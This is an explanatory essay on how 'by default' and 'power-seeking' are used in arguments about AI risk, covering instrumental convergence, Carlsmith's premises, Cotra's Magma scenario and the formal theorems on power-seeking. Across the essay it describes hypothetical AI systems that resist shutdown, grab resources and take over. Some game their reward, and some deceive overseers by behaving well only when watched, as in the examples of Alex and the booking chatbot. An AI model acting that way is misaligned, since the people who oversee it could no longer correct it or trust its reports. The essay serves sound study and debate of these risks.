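# What "by default" and "power-seeking" mean in claims about AI behavior

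## The two phrases and the argument they appear in

"AI systems will seek power by default" is short for a warning that very capable AI systems will gather money, computing resources and influence, resist shutdown, and in the worst case take control of the future away from humanity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the reasoning behind it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. In their summary, advanced systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways while pursuing their goals. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) make the weaker claim that AIs with long-term goals "may be inclined to seek power". The phrase "by default" also appears in an objection they list to working on the problem, which is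 that people might "solve these problems by default" while trying to make AI useful.

Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the opening sentence. Suppose an engineer and a philosopher both believe that a very capable system, built with no attention to safety, would probably grab resources and avoid shutdown. They also agree that AI companies do pay attention to safety, and that their training makes such behavior rare. The philosopher accepts the sentence because she takes "by default" to mean "unless somebody prevents it", while the engineer rejects it because he takes the phrase to mean "in the systems that companies are likely to build". They may also read "seek power" differently. If a delivery robot keeps its battery charged so that it can finish its round, she may call that seeking a little power, while he uses the term only for attempts to control people.

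Neither of them has made a mistake about AI so far. The philosopher would be mistaken if she persuaded people to accept the sentence in her sense and then concluded that the systems now coming to market will probably try to take control. It would also be a mistake for the engineer to refute the sentence in his sense and then conclude that nobody needs to work on prevention.

Either step would be an equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument so that the argument seems valid when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives roughly this example: death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

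A straw man is a weaker or sillier claim that a critic attacks in place of the one an opponent holds. For example, if someone blames industrialization for global warming, a critic attacks a straw man by proving that industrialization does not cause every human ill.

A motte-and-bailey is the habit of asserting a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and then returning to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who coined the term, explains on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that it comes from a medieval castle whose owners lived on pleasant but exposed land (the bailey) and fled to a dank stone tower (the motte) when attacked. He distinguishes it from equivocation because the two claims need not share an ambiguous word and different people may defend them. He also observes that one way postmodernist writers retreat is by protesting that the critic has attributed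 something absurd to them. The same exchange can therefore look like a straw man to one side and a motte-and-bailey to the other, and the only way to settle which it was is to check what people had asserted beforehand.

### Agents, goals and reward

The warning concerns agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, emphasizes planning and describes an agentic system as one that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, fits this description, but a thermostat does not. Writing a good business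 plan on request is not enough to make a language model agentic, since the model may not be choosing its words to promote any objective. A developer can still make an agent out of such a model by building it into a larger system in which a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and returns the results to the model.

Carlsmith requires only that the system do something close enough to planning that predictions about a planner also hold for the system. None of this requires it to have feelings or cravings.

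A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else it values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but which averts trouble that would get in the way of the things people care about. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Humans often value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it might still have a reason to keep existing, because it can do more for a future goal if it is still there to work on it.

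Reward is a score that a training process gives to a system's behavior, then uses to adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. When OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, the hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. OpenAI did not reward either team for touching the blocks and ramps in that world. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get past the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. He adds that it is unclear how much planning to credit them with, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behavior.

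A system may end up pursuing a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on, so knowing the reward is not enough to know the system's final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys. When it was later placed among plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal had matched the reward in training but differed from it elsewhere. The reward can also differ from what the designers want. In another experiment Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

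### Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI that wants to count grains of sand and an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi could both use more computers. If the thesis is right, we might be able to predict some of what an advanced system will do without knowing its final goals.

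Later writers most often quote or adapt Bostrom's 2012 formulation. He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition.

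The word "implying" connects a claim about usefulness to a prediction about behavior. The first claim could be true even if no agent ever acted on it. Thorstad, who treats the two claims as separate, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

Bostrom's reason for the step is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals, which is why he concentrates on a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. He also names cases in which the step fails. An agent without inexpensive technology may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them, competitors may already have taken them, and a final goal may itself rule out some means. "Implying" is therefore best read as expressing a presumption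 that can fail in particular cases. The strength of this presumption is less clear. Bostrom writes of "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal in the sentence leading up to the formal statement, but the statement itself refers only to "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals, which could still exclude many goals.

Neither "power" nor "by default" occurs in Bostrom's statement. Tarsney notes that the concept of power plays little explicit part in the 2012 paper, and that many later researchers identified power as a convergent goal. Survival, resources and intelligence all increase what an agent can do, so it is natural to group them under "power". The phrase "by default" appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They attribute to him the view that sufficiently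 advanced systems of any design "would, by default, have incentives" to acquire such things as computing power. A system can have an incentive to do something without attempting it, as the bank example shows.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument from convergent goals to a catastrophe needs several more steps, which Carlsmith set out. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that plan in the sense given above; and that understand reasonably well what would follow from gaining or keeping power. He evaluates each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and sets 2070 as the deadline for the whole sequence. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's.

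| Premise | In plain words | Phrase that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build such systems. | Neither |
| 2. Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build and use them. | Neither |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways in use will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy. | Both |
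| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they seek power in unintended and very damaging ways. | Both |
| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | "Power-seeking" |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential. | Neither |

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5 percent that all six premises are true, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. A person can find the argument worrying without thinking the outcome is likely.

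The premises do not contain the phrase "by default". It appears in Carlsmith's support for the third and fourth premises, where he relies on his own version of instrumental convergence. He calls behavior misaligned when it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid might, in certain storms, send electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That behavior is misaligned, but it is not power-seeking in his sense. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its routing, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of a faulty objective, then "in general and by default" one should expect some unintended power-seeking from it too.

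That hypothesis is weaker than it may sound, because a system fits it if even one physically possible input would lead the system to seek power in an unintended way. A reader can therefore accept the hypothesis but doubt the fourth premise, which requires such inputs to arise in actual use and the resulting damage to be enormous (Carlsmith suggests over a trillion dollars in total).

Carlsmith presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. The grid system might plan cleverly for town A and never consider a plan that involves gaining power. He suggests that "the type of training we should expect by default" might build in habits of that sort. Within a few pages, he applies "by default" both to the expectation of power-seeking and to a kind of training that might prevent it. These uses are consistent, but a reader who assumes the phrase means the same thing in both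 passages will misread him. He says that the abstractions in this part of the argument might mislead.

"Power-seeking" also covers several things in his report. He sets aside agents that value power for its own sake and concentrates on power as a means to other ends. He says "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. He ends with humans losing control. Across the wider debate, "by default" has three readings and "power-seeking" has four. They can be combined in any pairing, so the opening sentence has twelve possible meanings.

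- "By default":
  - *No-effort reading*: what happens if nobody works to prevent it.
  - *Most-goals reading*: what holds for most of the goals an agent could have, on some way of counting goals.
  - *Current-training reading*: what the training methods now in use tend to produce, safety training included.
- "Power-seeking":
  - *Power as an end*: the agent values power for its own sake.
  - *Power as a means*: the agent represents power as useful and pursues it for that reason.
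  - *Power as options*: the agent's behavior leaves it able to bring about more outcomes, whatever its reason for acting.
  - *Power over people*: the agent gains control at the expense of human control.

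## "By default" as what happens if nobody works to prevent it

On the no-effort reading, "AI systems will seek power by default" means that a sufficiently capable system will seek power if nobody takes steps to prevent it. A doctor makes the same kind of conditional claim when she tells a patient that an infection will spread without antibiotics. She is not predicting that the infection will spread, because the patient may take the antibiotics. The chance that it spreads also depends on how likely he is to take them and how well they work.

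A forecast about AI needs the same extra information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 90 percent chance of seeking power if its developers take no countermeasures and a 5 percent chance if they do. If there is a 10 percent chance that they take none, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that they take none, the overall chance is 73 percent. The no-effort claim concerns only the 90 percent figure, so two people can agree on it and still make very different forecasts.

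### Omohundro's "unless"

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, already uses the conditional form. Omohundro identifies several "drives" that he expects in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and he calls them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The abstract does not use the phrase "by default".

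In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) illustrates the idea with a chess-playing robot. Unless its makers design it "very carefully", he argues, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources so that it can play more chess. An article in Scientific American makes a similar argument about a robot that fetches coffee and has an incentive to disable its off switch, and it also qualifies its warning with "If we are not careful".

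Omohundro also describes countermeasures that he expects to fail. To stop a robot from rewriting its own code, designers might block its access to the code or give it a kind of revulsion to changing itself. He thinks an intelligent system would treat either measure as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden computation. His "unless" therefore applies only when prevention works, and his claim still covers systems whose designers tried and failed.

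If "counteracted" meant "prevented by anything at all", the claim would be empty, because it would mean only that the drives are present unless they are absent. The word "explicitly" gives it content by implying that the drives will not disappear by accident. The claim would be wrong if ordinary training happened to give systems habits that keep them from seeking power, a possibility Carlsmith allows for.

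Later restatements changed Omohundro's wording. The EA Forum wiki entry *Basic AI drive* describes a tendency that virtually any AI system should have "by default unless explicitly counteracted by human designers". The entry adds both "by default" and "human designers" to the clause in Omohundro's abstract. Mentioning designers narrows the exception, since users, regulators or other AI systems might also counteract the tendency.

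Even if nobody works to prevent the behavior, a system will show it only if it can act in the world and understands enough about its own situation to see what would help it. A chess program that can only choose among legal moves cannot resist shutdown, however careless its makers were. A blog post hosted by Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), summarizes Omohundro's paper as a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have". Omohundro partly invited that reading by telling his audience that the argument covered all the systems discussed at the conference, but he limited it to systems that have become powerful enough.

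### What has to be missing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put "by default" in their summary of Omohundro's view and tried to prove a version of that view. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most, and some actions in one region yield resources it can use in another. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused.

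Suppose an agent does not care what happens in the region where humans live, and can extract at least as many resources there as it uses in doing so. Suppose also that these resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all of the agent's best plans then include taking resources from the human region.

The result extends to an agent that cares somewhat about the human region. Let *u* be the value of the best outcome the agent can get elsewhere without that region's resources, *v* the value of an outcome elsewhere it can get with them, and *d* the largest difference the state of the human region can make to the agent. If *v* > *u* + *d*, every best plan still takes the resources. For example, the agent takes them if *u* = 100, *v* = 130 and *d* = 20. If *d* is 40 instead, the theorem no longer applies, but the humans may still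 be unsafe, because the agent may care about their region in a way that conflicts with what they want.

The agent in this model leaves the region alone only if its own goals give it a strong enough reason to. The model includes no developers or safety work. An agent could have such a reason by luck, or lack it despite years of careful engineering. Benson-Tilsen and Soares bring in developers' work when they conclude that powerful systems "will not avert convergent instrumental incentives by default" and call for research on how to remove those incentives. Getting from the theorem to that conclusion requires assuming that suitable goals are unlikely to arise unless somebody aims for them, and that real systems resemble an agent that always finds the best plan. They acknowledge that their model cannot show when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way.

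Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, limits the thesis to "the vast majority of possible goals" and, in the same sentence, adds "by default and unless otherwise averted by some special case". "Vast majority" refers to a count of goals, as does Tarsney's "default tendency". The special case is a goal that some other strategy would serve better. For instance, a person who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, even if most other goals would favor doing so. Neither qualifier refers to safety work.

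The entry brings up developers' effort when it discusses an AI with a limited task and a built-in penalty for large side effects. Such a system might acquire only the resources it needs, but developers would have to work to build it, and if they failed, they would get the default outcome. This argument combines the two readings of "by default". If most goals lead to resource acquisition, and developers who don't work to prevent it end up with a system that has a goal typical of that majority, then the system will acquire resources. The second premise is about how development works, so counting goals cannot establish it.

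According to Arbital, claims about instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions", and they leave open how likely developers are to want an AI that avoids these strategies, to try to build one, and to succeed.

### Cotra's baseline

It is hard to assess a claim about missing effort until somebody specifies what developers do when the effort is missing. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, did this in July 2022. She argued that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

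- Companies race to build the most powerful models they can.
- Training on human feedback across many kinds of task is enough to produce models that can advance science on their own.
- Companies make only a "naive safety effort".

She found the assumption about training plausible. She adopted the other two, without claiming they were true, to work out what would happen if companies took only basic and obvious precautions.

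Cotra's imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. Finally, Magma trains it with rewards on tasks from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and much of the reward is based on human judgments. Cotra chose these steps because developers were already using each one in 2022. For example, GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, began by imitating people.

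Magma also does a lot of safety work. Its staff reward helpful and ethical behavior and penalize deceit. When they notice a fault, they create situations where Alex could repeat it, penalize Alex if it does, and then check in new situations that the fault is gone. Cotra describes this as broadly how companies were making their commercial products safer. Magma does not give feedback on Alex's internal computations or use advanced methods to help human judges evaluate a system that knows more than they do.

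"Without specific countermeasures" therefore describes a company that works hard on everyday safety but is not especially watchful for a takeover. Cotra's argument for expecting one anyway starts from the mistakes human judges make. When the judges are wrong about the facts, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. If this happens often enough, training favors a general strategy of doing whatever looks good to the judges. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research that soon moves too fast for humans to follow. At that point, Cotra argues, Alex could get more reward by seizing control than by continuing to please people, and seizing control would also serve most other goals it might have acquired. She called her claim "narrow, but strong", said she was not confident of it, and did not think the scenario was the most likely way for such AI to arrive.

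Holden Karnofsky attached the same condition to his own warning in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, the blog that also published Cotra's essay. He wrote that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". That claim leaves open how likely countermeasures are. He argued separately that they may be scarce, because the dangers may not be obvious and companies will be under commercial pressure to move quickly.

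That probability can make a large difference. One commenter on *The Problem*, a post by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that a takeover would be three times less likely if people had three years to work on near-human systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent. Claims about the default outcome leave out this kind of work.

### Which effort belongs in the baseline

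"No effort" could mean no training on human preferences at all, ordinary product training, or everything a company does short of special precautions against takeover. Cotra included ordinary product safety work in her baseline, but someone else could leave it out. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that superintelligent systems could end up with a huge variety of final goals, "at least if they're built with current methods". Those methods include safety training, so the warning does not assume that developers make no effort.

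Whether a claim is true can depend on the choice. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to follow instructions and connected it to a customer's email and bank card so it can book travel. Halfway through a booking, the customer blocks the card. Someone might claim that the chatbot will, by default, try to get around the block. Doing so would be a small case of seeking power as a means, because access to money would help it finish the booking.

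Suppose the company trained the model to predict text, then rewarded it with an automatic score for completed bookings, without using any human preferences. In some practice runs the card was blocked, and the model earned the score by using an old card number it found in the email. The claim would be true of this chatbot. If the company had also left out the automatic score, the claim would be false because the model would not be trying to book anything. A pure text predictor might respond to a request for a flight by writing three more requests for flights.

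Next, the company adds ordinary product training. It pays people to compare records of what the chatbot did, and they give lower ratings to runs in which it used the old card, since no customer would tolerate that. The chatbot learns to report the problem and wait for instructions instead, so the claim is now false.

Suppose the company now does everything it can short of special precautions. It trains the chatbot on longer and harder jobs and gives it access to more accounts. It also plants old card numbers in test inboxes and penalizes any attempt to use them, until the chatbot passes every test. The claim is still false if the chatbot has learned to respect the customer's decision, but it is true again if the chatbot has learned to use another card only when nobody will find out. The test results would look the same in both cases.

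It is hard to say whether some safeguards belong in the baseline. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes companies that deliberately provoke false, harmful or toxic answers and then penalize them. One reader objected that hard-coded limits on a system's output would be a simpler way to prevent most of the failures he imagines. Such limits are part of ordinary product work if a company would install them anyway to protect its product, but a special precaution if it would install them only out of concern about takeover.

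A larger difficulty is that training on human feedback makes a product both useful and safer. Developers have used it to teach models to follow instructions. Cotra expects that, together with obvious safety measures, it would also deal with faults that keep a product off the market, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's entire codebase. A chatbot that overrides its customer's decisions is both unsafe and a bad product. A company that left out all the training that makes a chatbot safer might have nothing to sell.

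80,000 Hours reports the objection that people might solve these problems while trying to make AI useful, a hope that some call "alignment by default". The serious point behind it is that if nobody would sell a system built without any effort to prevent these problems, a warning about that system gives customers little information about the products they can buy. The claim about what would happen without that effort may still be true and worth knowing. Engineers need to know that a suspension bridge would fall without its cables, even though nobody would build one that way. A company might also use a system in-house that it would never sell.

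Cotra and Karnofsky reply that effort may remove the faults people can see and miss the rest. Karnofsky imagines an assistant that sends deceptive emails when its owner asks for a good television at a good price. He agrees that the company would probably notice and stop it, but he worries that training would still reward any deception that nobody noticed. Cotra similarly argues that if Magma penalized Alex for a failed attempt to seize control, Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

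The reply explains how someone can accept that product training works well and still expect a takeover, but it makes the warning much harder to test. Both a safe system and one that has learned when people are watching would produce a run of clean results. Cotra acknowledged that the two sides might keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence for years. The reply also assumes that the system understands how people oversee it and has learned to look good to them instead of doing what they intend. The example of the chatbot trained only on completed bookings needs neither assumption, because its training directly rewarded getting around the block. Cotra was not convinced by the suggestion that training might naturally favor honest strategies, but her case against it is an argument about incentives, not a measurement. The case for the no-effort claim is therefore most straightforward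 for a product that few companies would sell, and it becomes more speculative as the baseline includes more of what companies do.

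## "By default" as what holds for most possible goals

On the most-goals reading, "AI systems will seek power by default" is true if most possible goals would lead a capable agent to seek power, whatever developers do.

"Most" is hard to apply to goals because there are infinitely many possible ones. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second, so comparing the two totals doesn't help. To say that most goals favor one action, we have to choose a set of outcomes, a way of assigning values to them, and a way of counting the assignments.

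Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. A goal gives each of these three outcomes a number showing how much the player values it. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so four of the six goals favor staying alive. The same holds for any three different numbers. Leaving ties aside, the infinite collection of goals therefore divides into groups of six, and four goals in each group favor staying alive.

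Someone could object to each choice behind this count. The player might care how he reached the cherry as well as whether he did. Weighting all six arrangements equally makes sense if we know nothing about the player, but game designers rarely reward players for dying.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney uses probabilities instead of counting arrangements. He imagines that a random process gives an agent its values and asks how likely the agent is to choose each option. The process must meet three conditions:

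- *Symmetric*: swapping values between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- *Regular*: the process does not rule out any range of assignments in advance.
- *Almost surely non-uniform*: the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

A "random agent" gets its values from a process like this and picks the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes' values weighted by probability. It breaks ties at random. The three conditions are meant to express ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it prefers cherries to apples.

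Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose we rank the positions an agent could put itself in, for example by how much power they give it. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is always at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each grade has to hold for every random process that meets the three conditions.

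Suppose one position offers everything another does and something more. Some agents will want the extra and choose the first position. The rest will be indifferent and pick at random. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose the first position, but not certain to, which makes this a case of strict convergence. For absolute convergence, the first position has to improve every agent's chances of getting what it wants, as more money or computing power might.

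We cannot always predict an agent's choice without knowing about the process that produced it, though. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options, illustrated here with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second. Tarsney's conditions allow a process that nearly always produces agents much like the first, and also one that nearly always produces agents much like the second, so we would need to know something about the process to predict the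 choice. He concludes that no ranking of every possible position by power can be reliably convergent.

### The theorem about keeping options open

Most later theorems about power-seeking build on a result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's model, the world has a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state and collects that state's reward. A discount rate sets how much less the agent cares about later rewards. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows the best available plan.

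One of their examples has two rooms and a shutdown state. At the start, the agent can enter either room or shut down permanently. Each room has a lower spot and an upper spot. In the right room, the agent can stay in either spot forever or move between them. The left room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper spot.

Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room. Suppose both spots on the left are worth 2 and both on the right are worth 1, so the agent goes left. If we swap the values of each left spot and its counterpart, the agent goes right. This swap turns every assignment of values that favors left into one that favors right, and it never turns two assignments into the same one. So at least as many assignments favor right as favor left.

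The same swap does not always turn an assignment that favors right into one that favors left. Suppose the upper right spot is worth 3, the lower left spot is worth 2, and everything else is worth 0. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward goes right and collects 3 at every step. After the swap, the upper left spot is worth 3 and the lower right spot is worth 2. The agent can be in the upper left spot only every other step, for an average of 1.5, but it can collect 2 at every step in the lower right spot, so it still goes right.

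Turner and colleagues generalize this argument. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabeled copy of the futures open after another, then, under some conditions about which states it can reach, the first action "tends to be optimal". They define this by taking any assignment of rewards and listing every way of rearranging its values among the states. In their comparison, each rearrangement counts as a vote for the action it makes better, and the action that keeps more options open never loses. It can tie, so "most" can mean as little as half, but they also show that an action with strictly more useful options wins outright for some assignments of rewards.

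"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for agents that care only about long-run average reward, most ways of rearranging the rewards among states lead the agent not to stay forever in any one particular state if it could stay in others instead. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. For the same reason, a robot tends not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it can still cross that spot on the way elsewhere.

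The proof does not cover harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet understand formally when one agent's power-seeking reduces the power of others. They also acknowledge that counting every rearrangement equally is a choice, and that developers may be more likely to specify some than others.

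Real systems rarely find the best plan, so Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents do. They require only that changes to an agent's settings, such as the reward used to train it, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. Far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room than if it stays. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to leave that room, whatever the reward, so their result does not apply to it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing the reward can send it almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect and will produce agents more prone to seek power. This is still a claim about most settings of the reward, and developers do not choose those settings at random.

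### Shutdown and the number of outcomes

Suppose an operator is about to switch off a robot. If the robot lets her, the only outcome is being off, but if it stops her, it can go to the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Each of these four outcomes gets a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the robot chooses the outcome with the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the robot stays on with probability 3/4.

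The calculation assumes that the robot loses no value by stopping the operator. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the robot loses 0.2 by stopping her, the probability that it stays on falls to about 55 percent. If it loses 0.5, the probability falls to about 27 percent. Tarsney points out that such figures generally depend on exactly how the values are distributed, and that the most interesting question is whether an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing.

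The figure also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the operator lets the robot choose which of six harmless parking bays it will be switched off in. If we count each bay as a separate outcome with its own random value, there are nine outcomes, and six of them involve shutdown. With no penalty for resisting, the robot accepts shutdown with probability 6/9. If the robot does not care where it is parked, the six bays always have the same value, and the probability returns to 1/4. Both answers are correct under their own assumptions, and choosing between them requires knowing something about the robot's goals.

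Thorstad raises this problem for the theorem itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most rearrangements favor entering Dreamland at least as much as entering either room.

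Thorstad considers two replies. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a huge network of states is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

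The second reply is more plausible, though one could try to rescue the argument by counting only the differences that matter to the agent. Dreamland would then count as one outcome for an agent with no interest in sheep, but as many for an agent that likes variety in its sheep. This is sensible, but it uses information about the agent's goals, and the most-goals reading was appealing because it seemed to need none.

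Tarsney's argument about survival avoids some of this trouble. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, and he suggests that, with some idealization, an agent that survives could get the same result by doing nothing. Survival then gives the agent every outcome that shutdown would, and possibly more, so the argument doesn't require counting outcomes. It fails if shutdown offers something the agent cannot get by doing nothing, such as the dreams in Dreamland, or if the agent cares about whether it is switched off and not only about what happens afterwards.

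### What an agent would do with other values

Thorstad's second objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. He describes an agent in the two-room world that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each spot in the left room, and 1 to each spot in the right room. This agent shuts itself down. It would go right if we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a spot on the right, and left if we swapped it with that of a spot on the left. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. But the agent does not have those rearranged values, so we learn very little from them about what it will do.

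The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad thinks the worry is most naturally understood this way, as the concern that with slightly different training, an agent that accepts shutdown might have become one that resists it. He answers with a comparison to people. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, three of the four are crimes. By the arithmetic of the robot example, three quarters of the rearrangements then favor a crime, even though he is no more dangerous than before.

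The comparison is a good objection to treating the fraction of rearrangements as the probability that a particular agent will misbehave. It is less convincing as a reason to expect AI systems to be safe. Thorstad is confident about himself because he knows how people acquire their values and has much evidence about his own. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need only imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. That depends on how well training works and on whether the agent comes to care about what it has learned. The theorem does not address either question, and Thorstad notes that the model does not represent training or the learning of values.

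### Gallow's random desires

Gallow examines the claim, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that "without careful planning" we should treat her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. This assumption links the most-goals reading to the no-effort reading, because it treats desires formed without planning as randomly drawn. He does not defend the assumption, and he thinks it is fair to object that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

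Gallow's random sampling rests on three assumptions. Sia's expected satisfaction is the same for every way the world could turn out. Her actual satisfaction with each outcome is as likely to be above that level by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much she likes some possibilities tells us nothing about how much she likes others. Tarsney does not need the last assumption. Gallow also allows Sia to care about what she does as well as what results from it. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

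Gallow finds that Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off choice between two. Suppose that if the robot stays on, a lottery decides whether it goes to the kitchen, the garden or the garage. The value of staying on is now the average of three random values. If the distribution is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so the probability of staying on drops from 3/4 to 1/2. The robot favored staying on before because it could later choose among the three outcomes, and having three outcomes makes no difference without that choice.

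Gallow does find three biases. One is that when Sia has more than two options and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead almost anywhere tends to have a middling expected value, because good and bad possibilities average out. An action with a predictable result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, the probabilities that Sia chooses each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

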